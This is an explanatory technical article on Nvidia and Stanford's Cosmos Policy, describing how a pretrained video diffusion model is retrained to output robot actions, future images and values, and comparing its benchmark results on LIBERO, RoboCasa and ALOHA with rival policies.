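# Cosmos Policy: Nvidia's video model for robot planning and control

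## What is Cosmos Policy, and what does one need to know to follow it?

Cosmos Policy is a robot control model that researchers at Nvidia and Stanford University presented in January 2026. They started from Cosmos-Predict2, a two-billion-parameter Nvidia model that generates short videos, and trained it further on recordings of people steering robots. The finished model takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. It outputs the robot's next movements, the images the cameras should show afterwards, and a numerical estimate of how well the task will end.

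Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) first described the model on 22 January 2026 in *Cosmos Policy*, an eleven-author paper that grew out of an internship at Nvidia. The project page lists six of the eleven as affiliated only with Nvidia, Percy Liang and Chelsea Finn with Stanford, and the other three, including first author Moo Jin Kim, with both. According to Nvidia's model card, *Cosmos-Policy-LIBERO-Predict2-2B*, the code went onto GitHub and the trained weights onto Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the same day as the paper. The licence rules out commercial use. The training data are also public. Joshi, Lin and colleagues presented the model to developers on Hugging Face in *Introducing NVIDIA Cosmos Policy for Advanced Robot Control*. The paper then went to ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, which scheduled its 2026 main programme for 23 to 25 April.

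Nvidia introduced the model on its developer forum as a "unified brain" for robot control. One network does the acting, predicting and judging, but no single set of weights runs every robot. Nvidia released four sets: one for LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for one arm; one for RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen; and two for ALOHA, a real research robot with two arms. The name Cosmos Policy refers to both the method and these four sets of weights.

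### Policies, demonstrations and action chunks

One of the ALOHA tasks can illustrate most of the terms. A ziploc bag with a plastic slider lies on a table, with a piece of candy to its right. The robot has to grip the slider with its right arm, hold the upper-left corner of the bag with its left, pull the bag open, pick up the candy and drop it in. These movements must be accurate to within millimetres. One camera views the scene from above, and there is another on each wrist.

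A policy is the function that turns a robot's sensor readings and an instruction into movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(A | o), where o is the camera images, the instruction and the joint positions, and A is the movements. This is a probability distribution over movements rather than one fixed answer, because there is usually more than one good way to pick up a piece of candy.

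The policy learns these movements through imitation learning. People steer the robot through the task while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands. Each recording is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the policy until its commands match the person's in the same situation. Kim and colleagues trained one policy on 185 demonstrations from their four ALOHA tasks, including 45 for the bag.

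A known weakness of imitation is that small errors accumulate. If a gripper closes slightly off the slider, the robot is in a situation that no demonstration contains, which makes its next command more likely to be wrong. It helps if the policy predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of movement commands that the robot carries out before the policy predicts again, because the policy then has fewer chances to make a mistake. Kadam and Parsa trace this practice to ACT, an earlier policy for cheap two-armed robots.

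On ALOHA, a chunk holds 50 commands and takes two seconds to carry out. An attempt at the bag can last up to 44 seconds, so the network makes at most 22 decisions. The robot can't react to anything that happens during a chunk. If the slider slips out of the gripper early in a chunk, the arm keeps pulling until the chunk ends.

### World models and values

With so few decisions to make, it would be useful to know the likely result of each one. A world model is a function that predicts the next state of the surroundings from the current state and an action. For the bag, the input would be the current camera images and a chunk in which the right gripper moves back. The output would be the images two seconds later, with the slider either pulled along or left behind.

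A prediction alone does not tell the robot whether the outcome is any good, and for that one needs a value. Kim and colleagues give a reward only at the end of an attempt, a number R between 0 and 1 for how much of the task the robot has achieved. The value of the state at time t is

V(s) = E[γ^(H−t) · R],

where H is the moment the attempt ends and γ is a discount factor. In words, the value is the final reward that the policy can expect from this point on, marked down according to how much time still separates it from the end. An open bag with the candy hanging above it should get a value close to 1, and a bag that has slid out of the left gripper a much lower one. To obtain training data, the researchers label each moment of a recording with the discounted result that the recording actually ended in.

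Here "state" means the camera images and joint positions that the network receives. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these only approximate the true state of the table. With the bag the approximation is rough, because the robot's arms often block the cameras' view.

### Latent video diffusion

Cosmos Policy is built on Cosmos-Predict2-2B-Video2World, a video generator that takes one starting image and a text description and produces the frames that might follow. This generator is a latent video diffusion model, a type of model that learns to remove noise added to compressed video.

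A separate encoder first compresses the video. It replaces each group of four frames with one block of numbers, called a latent frame, that has an eighth of the frames' height and width and 16 numbers at each position. Four frames of 8 × 8 pixels in three colours make 768 numbers, which the encoder reduces to 16, so the video shrinks by a factor of 48. The first image of a video gets its own latent frame so that the model can start from a single picture.

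During training, the computer adds random noise to the latent frames and the network learns to recover the clean version. Kim and colleagues state the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

E ‖D(x₀ + n; σ, c) − x₀‖².

Here x₀ is the clean sequence of latent frames, n the noise, σ its strength, c the text description and D the network. The expression is the squared distance between the network's reconstruction and the original, averaged over many videos and draws of noise. The latent frame of the starting image stays clean, so the network learns to generate the frames that follow it.

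To generate a video, the computer starts by filling the empty places in the sequence with pure noise. The network removes part of the noise in each of several passes, called denoising steps, until the sequence is clean. A decoder then turns the latent frames back into pictures.

This procedure suits robots because it can learn several different movements for the same situation. Suppose that half of the demonstrators reach for the candy on the left and half for the one on the right. A policy that learns to give one best guess will tend towards the average and reach between the two. A diffusion model draws a sample, and different starting noise can lead it to either candy. Kim and colleagues reasoned that a learning method that captures the variety of videos should also capture the variety of movements. So they put the movements, joint positions and values in the places of latent frames, a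 step they call latent frame injection, and left the learning method largely unchanged.

### Why start from video?

Robot recordings are scarce and expensive, so most current policies start from a model already trained on internet data. This has usually been a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text. Further training on robot data makes it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The term dates from RT-2, whose developers, as Kadam and Parsa recount, expressed robot actions as text tokens and trained on web and robot data together. A VLA has broad knowledge of objects and words, which a robot needs to recognise a kind of bag that appears in none of its demonstrations.

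Kim and colleagues object that image-text pairs are mostly static. A model can learn from a captioned picture that it contains a ziploc bag, but not how the plastic buckles when someone pulls on the slider. A model that has learned to continue millions of videos has had to pick up something about causes, motion and physics. A later Nvidia post, *Beyond VLAs*, also argues that a vision-language model learns to describe the world but not how it changes, using the examples of a gripper closing on a mug and a towel being folded.

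The argument about training data is plausible, but Kim and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis, and Nvidia has video models to promote. Tests of Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 offer some indirect support. Kadam and Parsa report that when the developers removed parts of the model's training data, the web data turned out to help mainly with objects absent from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. That fits the idea that images and text teach a robot more about what things are than about how to handle them, but it does not show that video would teach the handling. VLAs have also often been trained on robot data before anyone adapts them to a particular robot, an advantage Cosmos-Predict2 lacked. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, was trained on about 10,000 hours of such data.

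Policies built on video models are now called world action models, or WAMs. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) distinguishes them from VLAs by their output. From past observations and an instruction, a VLA predicts an action chunk, while a WAM predicts the chunk together with the observations that will follow. Cosmos Policy is a WAM by that definition. In *From World Models to World Action Models*, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give a looser definition, which requires only that action generation be coupled, directly or indirectly, with the prediction of observations. A robot can therefore run on a WAM without ever using a prediction to choose its actions.

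### What the authors wanted to simplify

Earlier systems than Cosmos Policy also used video models to control robots. UniPi, which *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (2026) counts among the early ones, first generates a video of the future and then recovers the actions from it. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "imagine-then-execute". One network generates a video of the bag opening. A second, usually an inverse dynamics model, takes the present image and a predicted one and computes the movements that lead from the present to the prediction. The second network depends on the first network's video, so if the video shows the slider gliding open with no gripper on it, no movement of the arms will reproduce that.

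Some later designs skip generating the finished video and feed the video model's internal features to the action network. This saves computing time, but it leaves engineers no video to inspect.

Kim and colleagues object that both designs are complex. Each needs a newly designed action module and several rounds of training, typically one for the video model and another for the action module. Cosmos Policy needs no new component and only one round of training, on robot demonstrations. But a split system, as Zhang and colleagues point out, can train its video half on recordings without action data, which are far more plentiful. In its single round, Cosmos Policy learns from robot recordings with actions attached, and it relies on the original video training for everything else.

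Two models from 2025, the Unified Video Action model (UVA) and Unified World Models (UWM), had already used a single network to predict future frames and actions together. Both networks are custom designs, and Kim and colleagues object that they therefore could not start from a pretrained video model and had to learn how things move from robot data. This is partly self-criticism, as Yihuai Gao and Shuran Song co-wrote both the UVA and Cosmos Policy papers. Kim, Finn and Liang had earlier written OpenVLA-OFT, one of the VLAs that Cosmos Policy competes with.

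Planning with a learned model dates back at least to Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1991. A Dyna program learns from both real experience and experience generated by its own model of its surroundings. Dreamer trains its policy on a learned model's predictions, and TD-MPC uses such a model to search over short sequences of actions. Kim and colleagues note that work in this tradition uses separate modules for the policy, world model and value function, and typically trains them from scratch. Cosmos Policy uses one architecture for all three and starts from a pretrained video model.

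### Acting directly and acting after planning

Cosmos Policy is a robot model that predicts future states. It has two modes, which use these predictions very differently, so it is only partly accurate to say that the model predicts before it acts.

In the direct mode, the network generates one action chunk, the future images and the value together. The robot carries out the chunk, and the control software discards the images and value unless someone wants to view the images. The software does not compare the predicted images with the goal, and a low value does not stop the arm. The images show only the moment at the end of the chunk, not a video of the movement leading up to it.

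In planning mode, the robot uses the network's predictions to choose its actions. The network proposes several action chunks, predicts the result of each and estimates its value, and the robot carries out the chunk with the highest value. If the predicted image for one way of pulling the slider shows that the gripper has lost it, another chunk can score higher. The model must therefore be able to predict failures, which demonstrations rarely contain, so Kim and colleagues trained a second copy of the network on recordings of policies attempting the tasks, including failed attempts. Nvidia released this copy as the second of its two ALOHA models.

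Most of the headline results come from the direct mode, including the success rates of 98.5% on LIBERO and 67.1% on RoboCasa and the average score of 93.6 on the ALOHA robot. Kim and colleagues tried planning on two of the four ALOHA tasks, from deliberately difficult starting positions, and report an average gain of 12.5 points. *Cosmos Policy*, the guide for developers by Kim, Dong and Gu, explains how to train and run only the direct mode, on the grounds that it reaches state-of-the-art results by itself and that planning makes the system slower and more complicated.

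## How does a video model become a network that acts, predicts and judges?

Both modes run on a network that Nvidia built for video alone. According to its model card, *Cosmos Predict2 2B Video2World*, the base model takes one image or five frames of video, plus a description of fewer than 300 words, and generates a clip of about five seconds. It has no input for joint positions and no output for movements or values, and it shows a scene from only one camera. Kim and colleagues overcame these limits without adding a layer, by changing what the frames of the "video" contain and which of them the network has to generate, and then adjusting the noise.

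### The video model underneath

The encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder, which comes from Wan2.1, another video generator. According to *Wan* (2025), this network has only 127 million parameters. *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) attributes the four-fold compression in time to two blocks of layers that each halve the number of time steps. The first image has its own latent frame, so a clip of 81 frames becomes 1 + 80/4 = 21 latent frames.

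The encoder is causal, so a frame can affect the encoding of later frames but never of earlier ones. This matters for robot control because a training recording contains both present and future images, and the encoder processes them as one sequence. If the future images left traces in the latent frames of the present, the network could learn to rely on those traces for its predictions. It would then fail on a real robot, where the future images do not exist yet.

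The two billion parameters are in the diffusion transformer, the network that removes the noise. It cuts the latent frames into small patches and passes them through many rounds of three kinds of layer. In the self-attention layers, each patch can use information from every other patch in the sequence, in any frame. The cross-attention layers add information from the text, which a language model called T5-XXL has already turned into numbers. The feedforward layers then process each patch separately. Before each layer, adaptive layer normalisation rescales the signal according to the noise strength σ, so that the same weights can process heavily and lightly noised input differently.

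The transformer takes in blocks of numbers of a fixed shape and returns blocks of the same shape. None of these layers requires a latent frame to be a picture, and Kim and colleagues rely on this property.

Cosmos Policy starts from the version of Cosmos-Predict2 that generates video of 832 × 480 pixels at 16 frames per second. A latent frame of such a video has an eighth of the video's width and height and 16 numbers at each position, so it holds 104 × 60 × 16 = 99,840 numbers. For the robots, Cosmos Policy shrinks every camera image to 224 × 224 pixels, so a latent frame holds 28 × 28 × 16 = 12,544 numbers, about an eighth as many.

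The base model is not a reliable simulator. Nvidia warns that objects in the videos it generates can disappear or change shape, and that interactions between objects are often imprecise. A gripper touching a plastic slider is one such interaction, so the network has to learn a good deal from the robot recordings that it did not learn from the videos it was first trained on.

### Eleven places for a robot with three cameras

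For ALOHA, the two-armed robot with the ziploc bag, the sequence has eleven places. The order below follows the developer guide by Kim and colleagues, and the sizes come from Nvidia's model card for this robot, *Cosmos-Policy-ALOHA-Predict2-2B*.

| Place | Content | Size before encoding or copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blank | – |
| 1 | Current joint positions | 14 numbers |
| 2–4 | Current images from the three cameras | 224 × 224 pixels each |
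| 5 | Action chunk | 50 commands × 14 numbers = 700 |
| 6 | Joint positions after the chunk | 14 numbers |
| 7–9 | Images after the chunk | 224 × 224 pixels each |
| 10 | Value of the state after the chunk | 1 number |

The sequence is ordered (s, a, s′, V(s′)), where s is the present state, a is the action chunk, s′ is the state after the robot carries out the chunk, and V(s′) is the value of that later state. The length of the sequence depends on the number of cameras. RoboCasa has one wrist camera and two fixed ones and needs eleven places. LIBERO has two cameras and needs nine, and a robot with a single camera would need seven.

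Places 2 to 4 in this sequence show one instant from three cameras, and places 7 to 9 show another instant two seconds later, so the sequence does not run through time as a video does. The network also receives nothing from before the present. If an arm now hides the piece of candy from all three cameras, the network has no earlier image that might show it.

The computer first builds the sequence from ordinary images, with camera images in their places and all-zero images as placeholders everywhere else. The encoder merges every four images into one latent frame, so the computer enters each image four times. Each latent frame then represents one camera's view at one moment instead of a blend of four views.

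Unlike later images, the first image of any video is compressed by the encoder only in height and width. A camera image in place 0 would therefore get a latent frame with a different structure from its counterpart in the predicted future, so Kim and colleagues put a blank there. For ALOHA, the encoder receives 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 images, of which 24 show a camera view and 17 are blank.

The encoder turns the 41 images into eleven latent frames. Latent frames 1, 5, 6 and 10 come from blank images. In a step called latent frame injection, the computer overwrites these four with the joint positions, the action chunk and the value. The encoder never processes movements, so nobody had to design or train an encoder for them.

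### Filling a frame with 112 numbers

An action chunk is much smaller than a latent frame. For LIBERO's one-armed robot, Nvidia gives the chunk as 16 commands of seven numbers each, six for moving and turning the gripper and one for opening or closing it. The chunk therefore has 112 numbers, while the frame has room for 12,544.

The computer first rescales each of the seven dimensions so that its values lie between −1 and +1. For example, if the recorded values of one dimension ran from −1.2 to 0.8, a value of 0.3 would become 0.5. The computer then writes the 16 commands one after another in a row of 112 numbers and repeats the row 112 times. It arranges the resulting 12,544 numbers into a block of 28 × 28 × 16, which they fill exactly.

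When the robot runs, the same steps happen in reverse. The network generates a block of 12,544 numbers, and the computer averages the 112 copies of each number and converts the averages back to their original scale. The joint positions go through the same procedure. The value is a single number, so its copies fill all 12,544 positions. A value of 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.8 on the scale from −1 to +1, and the computer averages the whole block to recover it. The decoder is needed only if someone wants to see the predicted images.

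On ALOHA, 896 copies of the 14 joint positions fill a frame exactly, but 17 copies of the 700-number chunk leave 644 places over. Those places have to hold part of another copy or some filler.

Averaging the 112 copies makes the output steadier, but it can't remove an error they all share. If the copies' errors were independent, the average would have an error about √112, or 10.6, times smaller than a single copy's, but they aren't, because one network produces every copy from the same images. If the network gets the slider's position wrong, all the copies shift in the same direction, and so does the average.

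Copying also determines how much each item counts in training. Every latent frame holds 12,544 numbers, so the single value number, copied to fill a frame, counts as much in a plain squared error as an entire camera image. Without copying, the 112 action numbers would make up less than one percent of a frame, and errors in them would barely affect the training loss.

Kim and colleagues stress that they changed nothing in the architecture, which is true of the layers, but the data look very unlike a video. Decoded as a film, the sequence would jump from black to one camera, then to another, with frames in between that aren't pictures at all. By contrast, Nvidia cut the training videos for the next model in the series, Cosmos-Predict2.5, at every change of shot so that no clip contained a jump, according to *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025). Training Cosmos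 Policy adjusts all of the transformer's weights, and Kim and colleagues report that the network learns to generate the new kinds of frame. How much of its knowledge of video survives this training is a question for experiments.

### One network with three tasks

In the base model, only the opening of the video stays clean. Kim and colleagues vary which frames are clean, and in this way they train one set of weights for three tasks. One can write the loss as the base model's, with a mask m added:

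E ‖m ⊙ (D(x₀ + m ⊙ n; σ, c) − x₀)‖².

The clean sequence x₀ now includes the injected frames. The mask m is 1 in the frames the network has to generate and 0 in the frames it receives. The sign ⊙ means multiplying two blocks number by number, so only the frames with m = 1 get noise, and only errors in those frames count.

The mask can take three forms:

| Task | Clean places | Noised places | Share of each batch |
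|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: p(a, s′, V ∣ s) | 0–4 | 5–10 | 50% |
| World model: p(s′, V ∣ s, a) | 0–5 | 6–10 | 25% |
| Value function: p(V ∣ s, a, s′) | 0–9 | 10 | 25% |

The expression p(a, s′, V ∣ s) is the probability of a chunk, a later state and a value, given the present state. In the world model task, the network also receives the chunk, and in the value function task it receives both the chunk and the later state.

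A batch is the group of samples used for one update of the weights. On ALOHA a batch holds 200 samples, so 100 train the policy, 50 the world model and 50 the value function. Only the pattern of clean and noised frames indicates which task the network is doing.

In the policy task, Kim and colleagues also train the model to predict the later state and its value, although the robot only carries out the predicted actions (a). Success rates fall when they remove these additional targets.

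The three tasks also overlap. By the chain rule of probability,

p(a, s′, V ∣ s) = p(a ∣ s) · p(s′ ∣ s, a) · p(V ∣ s, a, s′).

The world model covers the last two factors on the right, and the value function covers the last. A network that had learned the policy task perfectly would therefore have learned the other two tasks as well, at least for the kinds of movement in the demonstrations. Separate training is still useful in practice because the network needs to practice predicting the result of a given action chunk, and in the policy task it always generates the chunk itself. Separate training also allows the network to learn from failures without teaching the robot to copy them.

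Even human demonstrations include such failures. In LIBERO and RoboCasa, roughly 10 to 20 percent of the demonstrations do not complete the task when the simulator replays the recorded commands. Kim and colleagues exclude these from the half of the batch that trains the policy, but include them with the successful ones in the half that trains the world model and value function. LIBERO has 2,000 demonstrations, which gives the world model and value function about 200 to 400 failures they can learn from. On ALOHA, the operators collected the data more carefully and none of the demonstrations failed, so both halves of the batch use the same 185 successes.

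### What the value labels contain

In each training sample, the correct answer for place 10 is the recording's final reward R, discounted from the state after the chunk, not the current state.

The paper does not state the discount factor γ, so this example assumes 0.998. An attempt at the bag that fully succeeds after 800 commands, or 32 seconds, has R = 1. After the first chunk of 50 commands, 750 remain, and the label is 0.998⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22. The label rises to 0.45 halfway through, with 400 commands to go, and to 0.90 with 50 to go. In another attempt of the same length, the robot grips the slider and the corner of the bag but gets no further. This earns two fifths of the reward, so the halfway label is 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18.

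On ALOHA, every demonstration succeeds, so R is always 1. The label is γ raised to the number of remaining steps, and the network learns to estimate how far along the task is. Its training data has no example in which a bag slips away and the value drops. This is probably why Nvidia describes the ALOHA model's predicted images and values as mainly for visualisation, and recommends the second set of weights for planning.

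Labels of this kind can also be low for moments when the robot did nothing wrong. If it does everything right for 30 seconds and then drops the candy, each of those 30 seconds gets a low label. Over many recordings this evens out, because other attempts pass through similar states and end well, but a few hundred recordings may not be enough. Because a diffusion model draws a sample rather than computing an average, it can also give a high value on one draw and a low one on the next for a state from which half of the attempts succeed.

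### More noise in training

Robot control also tolerates less error than video. Few viewers will notice if the texture of a tablecloth is slightly wrong, but a command that puts the gripper a few millimetres to the side of the slider makes the robot miss it. Kim and colleagues found that the base model's treatment of noise was good enough for pictures but not for movements, and changed it in two ways.

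The first change concerns the noise used in training. For each sample, the computer draws a noise strength σ at random. In the base model, the logarithm of σ follows a normal distribution with mean 1.39 and standard deviation 1.2, so half of the draws fall below about 4 and only about 3 percent exceed 40. But generation begins at σ = 80, where the sequence is almost pure noise. The network therefore gets very little training at the noise level where it has to start, and Kim and colleagues argue that a poor first step leads to errors in later ones.

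Cosmos Policy draws 70 percent of samples from the old distribution and the other 30 percent uniformly between 1 and 85, which raises the share of samples above 40 to about 18 percent.

Strong noise also matters for movements because the action numbers are copied, though Kim and colleagues do not mention this reason. Each copy of an action number receives its own random noise, and averaging the copies cancels much of it. At σ = 4, the average over LIBERO's 112 copies carries noise of only 4/√112 ≈ 0.38, on a scale from −1 to +1, so the network can recover much of the command from the noised frame while barely using the camera images. At σ = 80, the noise in the average is about 7.6, which is too strong for this, and the network has to work out from the images and the instruction what the arm should do. A robot needs that ability, and the network learns it mostly from the strongly noised samples.

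Too little noise during training also harms video generation, though less than it harms robot control. Neighbouring pixels in a sharp image resemble each other, and *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* warns that weak noise may fail to break up this similarity, so the model learns less about the structure of the scene. A frame made of 112 identical copies is an extreme case. While training Cosmos-Predict2.5, the same Nvidia team saw abrupt, unnatural transitions in its videos and suspected that the model had trained too little on strong noise. They took 5 percent of the training samples from the top 2 percent of the noise range, and the transitions became much rarer.

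Nvidia has since applied the Cosmos Policy method to Cosmos-Predict2.5, which uses a different noise formula. A number t between 0 and 1 sets the mixture (1 − t)·x + t·ε of clean data x and noise ε, and the network learns the difference ε − x instead of the clean data. To favour strong noise, the computer replaces each drawn t by

βt / (1 + (β − 1)t).

The newer version of Cosmos Policy uses β = 5, which turns a draw of 0.5 into 0.83. Kim and colleagues found that raising β improved performance up to a point and then made it worse. The newer version has similar training errors to the old one on actions, images and values, so latent frame injection does not depend on one particular noise formula.

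### An earlier stop when generating

The second change is to end generation at a higher noise level. The original schedule lowers σ from 80 to 0.002, and its last steps deal with barely visible noise. Kim and colleagues found that these steps were less accurate than the earlier ones, so they lower σ only to 4. The output is still a clean sequence, because the network estimates the noise-free data at every step, and the estimate at σ = 4 becomes the result.

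The Cosmos Policy paper reports that the earlier stop lowers the average error in actions, future states and values, on both training and validation samples. It also reports that the new training distribution makes actions more accurate and raises the success rate. It gives no separate success figures for either change, so one can't tell how much of the model's performance depends on them. The paper also states that the 70/30 split was not tuned. About 36 percent of the training draws still fall below σ = 4, at noise levels that never occur when the finished model runs. Training on them may help the network indirectly, but a better split could well exist.

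### Generating at once or from left to right

A trained network can fill places 5 to 10 in two ways. In parallel generation, which the direct mode uses, all six frames start as noise and the network denoises them together, in five steps for the simulated robots and ten for ALOHA.

In left-to-right, or autoregressive, generation, the network first produces the chunk. That chunk is inserted as a clean frame, and the network generates the later state, meaning the joint positions and images. These are also inserted as clean frames, and the network then generates the value. Each stage corresponds to one factor in the chain rule above. On ALOHA, planning uses ten steps for the chunk, five for the later state and five for the value, so even a single pass takes twenty steps, twice as many as the parallel method.

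For a perfectly trained network, parallel and left-to-right generation would produce the same distribution of results. Kim and colleagues say only that left-to-right generation "may provide higher-quality predictions", and use it for planning. It also has an advantage that does not depend on image quality, because the network finishes the chunk before predicting what follows from it. In parallel generation the chunk and the images take shape together, so a chunk that will miss the slider can come with an image in which the gripper holds it, especially if the network has only trained on successes. Left-to-right generation also allows a different set of weights to take over after the chunk, as happens in planning mode.

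### The cost of training

Each of the three training runs took 48 hours on H100s, Nvidia data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The largest run used eight times as many processors as the smallest.

| | ALOHA | RoboCasa | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 185 | about 1,200 | about 2,000 |
| H100 processors | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| Processor hours | 384 | 1,536 | 3,072 |
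| Samples per batch | 200 | 800 | 1,920 |
| Weight updates | 50,000 | 45,000 | 40,000 |

Training for the real robot therefore took the least computing of the three. These figures exclude the training of Cosmos-Predict2 itself, which people who adapt the model don't have to repeat. A laboratory with only eight H100s can still train the LIBERO version by using a setting in the developers' guide that collects the results of eight smaller batches before each update. If the speed per processor stays the same, the run takes about 16 days instead of two.

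Training on ALOHA takes 50,000 updates of 200 samples each. That is ten million samples, or about 54,000 per demonstration. A minute of recording at 25 commands per second contains only 1,500 moments, so the network trains on the same recordings many times. Kim and colleagues justify the long training by noting that the error kept falling and the robots generally performed better. The same was true of the rival policies they trained.

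At the end of the ALOHA run, the average error in the predicted actions was 0.010 on a scale from −1 to +1, or half a percent of the full range. For a joint whose commands span 180 degrees, that would be 0.9 degrees. The figure comes from training samples that the network denoises in a single step, often from weak noise, so it understates the error for a robot that starts from pure noise in a new scene. The error for the future images was 0.085 for the overhead camera and 0.097 for the wrist cameras, compared with 0.008 for the future joint positions and 0.007 for the value. Kim and colleagues conclude that the network learns movements, positions and values faster than it learns images. The comparison is rough because the image frames use a different scale, and a frame that repeats 14 numbers is far easier to predict than a photograph of a crumpled bag.

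## How well does it perform when it acts without planning?

Kim and colleagues tested the trained model in two simulators, LIBERO and RoboCasa, and on the real two-armed ALOHA robot, since small errors on training samples do not show that a robot can complete a task such as opening a bag. In direct mode, Cosmos Policy had the highest average in all three settings, but some of these leads are much stronger evidence than others.

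### LIBERO

LIBERO simulates a single arm, a Franka Emika Panda. Kim and colleagues used its four main suites of ten tasks each, which test a policy on different layouts (Spatial), different objects (Object), different instructions (Goal) and tasks with several steps (Long). One Object task is to pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket. Each task has 50 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues ran every task 50 times with each of three random seeds, the starting values for a computer's random number generator, for a total of 6,000 trials. The arm receives 20 commands per second, so it carries out a chunk of 16 in 0.8 seconds before the network gets new images.

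The table gives success rates in percent. CogVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are VLAs, like π0 and π0.5. Diffusion Policy is a much smaller model that learns from the demonstrations alone.

| Policy | Average | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 97.6 |
| CogVLA | 97.4 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 95.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
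| π0.5 | 96.9 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| Diffusion Policy | 72.4 | 78.3 | 92.5 | 68.3 | 50.5 |

About half of Cosmos Policy's 1.1-point lead over CogVLA comes from the Long suite. Two other policies built around video prediction, UVA (90.0) and Video Policy (94.0), have scores for that suite only. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 and CogVLA score slightly higher than Cosmos Policy.

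Cosmos Policy failed in 1.5% of trials, about half as often as π0.5, which failed in 3.1%. If π0.5's score comes from the usual 2,000 trials, 50 for each of the 40 tasks, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

A high score on LIBERO is hard to interpret, because a policy can do well on the Object suite by nearly repeating recorded movements. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) found that in six of the suite's ten tasks, the object the arm must pick up is in the same place in all 50 standard starting states. In the other four it moves by at most 1.9 centimetres, and it is always within 5 millimetres of its position at the start of a training demonstration. They then moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres, keeping only the positions at which a separate model usually succeeded. Two VLAs had almost the same standard score, about 98%, but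 π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of these trials and X-VLA in 22.1%. They did not test Cosmos Policy, whose perfect score on the Object suite is consistent with either result. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built a version of the benchmark with altered scenes in *LIBERO-Plus*, also warn that success rates above 95% may hide fundamental weaknesses.

Several models have passed Cosmos Policy's 98.5% during 2026. *World Pilot* (Lin, Cui et al., 2026) lists Being-H0.7 at 99.2%. In September, *Learning Skills from Historical Action Trajectories* (2026) described a world action model that succeeded in 1,976 of 2,000 trials, or 98.8%, and in November *Beyond Which* (2026) introduced W³H-VLA, which scored 98.9%. The best of these beats Cosmos Policy by 0.7 points, or one trial in about 140. The six open models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) all score between 96.5% and 98.1%, so LIBERO no longer distinguishes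 good policies very well.

The Long suite still does so best, and five of those six models had their lowest score on it. Cosmos Policy does well there, with a score of 97.6%. That equals W³H-VLA's result and is 0.9 points below that of LingBot-VA, another world action model, in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026).

### RoboCasa

RoboCasa leaves more room for improvement. The standard test has 24 kitchen tasks, again for one Panda arm. The arm carries objects between counter, cabinet, sink, stove and microwave, opens and closes doors and drawers, turns taps and stove knobs, and places a mug under a coffee machine. *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out that the set leaves out tasks that require the robot to travel through the kitchen.

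Kim and colleagues ran ten trials per task in each of five scenes with each of three random seeds, or 3,600 trials across all tasks. None of the objects in these trials appear in the training data, and two of the five scenes also have a kitchen style that is not in the training data. The policy predicts 32 commands at a time, but the arm carries out only the first 16 before the policy predicts again.

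| Policy | Success rate (%) | Demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 67.1 | 50 |
| GR00T-N1.5 with HAMLET | 66.4 | 300 |
| FLARE | 66.4 | 300 |
| Video Policy | 66.0 | 300 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 64.1 | 300 |
| π0 | 62.5 | 300 |
| UWM | 60.8 | 1,000 |
| DP-VLA | 57.3 | 3,000 |
| UVA | 50.0 | 50 |

Kim and colleagues call 67.1% a new state of the art. The lead over the next best policies is 0.7 points, which is less than the uncertainty in the score itself. For a success rate p measured in n independent trials, the standard error is

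√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.671 × 0.329 / 3,600) ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8 points. If FLARE's score has a similar error, the error of the difference is about 1.1 points. One can't tell from these numbers which of the two is better.

*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2026), a study with some support from Nvidia, retested the released weights and got 65.9% on RoboCasa, in 1,200 trials, and 98.05% on LIBERO. Both results are within sampling error of the original ones, but 65.9% would have put Cosmos Policy just behind FLARE on RoboCasa.

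Cosmos Policy's success rate also varies widely by task. In another set of runs by Yuan and colleagues, with 30 trials per task, it closed a drawer and a single door every time, but it set up the coffee mug in only 6 trials and turned off the stove in 3.

Data efficiency is a much stronger claim. Cosmos Policy matched the best rivals with 50 demonstrations per task, while they used 300 or more. Earlier work had found that success on RoboCasa clearly rises with more training data, but Kim and colleagues deliberately left out a further 1,000 demonstrations that the benchmark offers, which were generated by a program called MimicGen. The only rival in their table with the same 50 demonstrations is UVA, which reached 50.0%. That is 17 points lower, far more than sampling error could explain.

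There are only 50 human demonstrations per task, so the rivals presumably filled out their training sets with generated ones, which may teach a policy less. Kim and colleagues also did not train Cosmos Policy on 300 demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether its advantage would last with more data. The figure of 50 counts only recordings of the kitchen tasks, but Cosmos Policy also benefits from the videos used to train Cosmos-Predict2, while UVA did not start from a pretrained video model. Cosmos Policy and UVA differ in design as well, so the 17-point gap does not measure the value of video training alone.

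By November 2026, two VLAs had reached the same level as Cosmos Policy with the same 50 demonstrations. In *SLA*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report 68.4% for their model SLA and 67.6% for their earlier method, Spatial Forcing. Both start from π0.5 and train its internal image features to resemble those of a separate 3D vision model. SLA's 1.3-point lead over Cosmos Policy is again hardly larger than the error of the difference.

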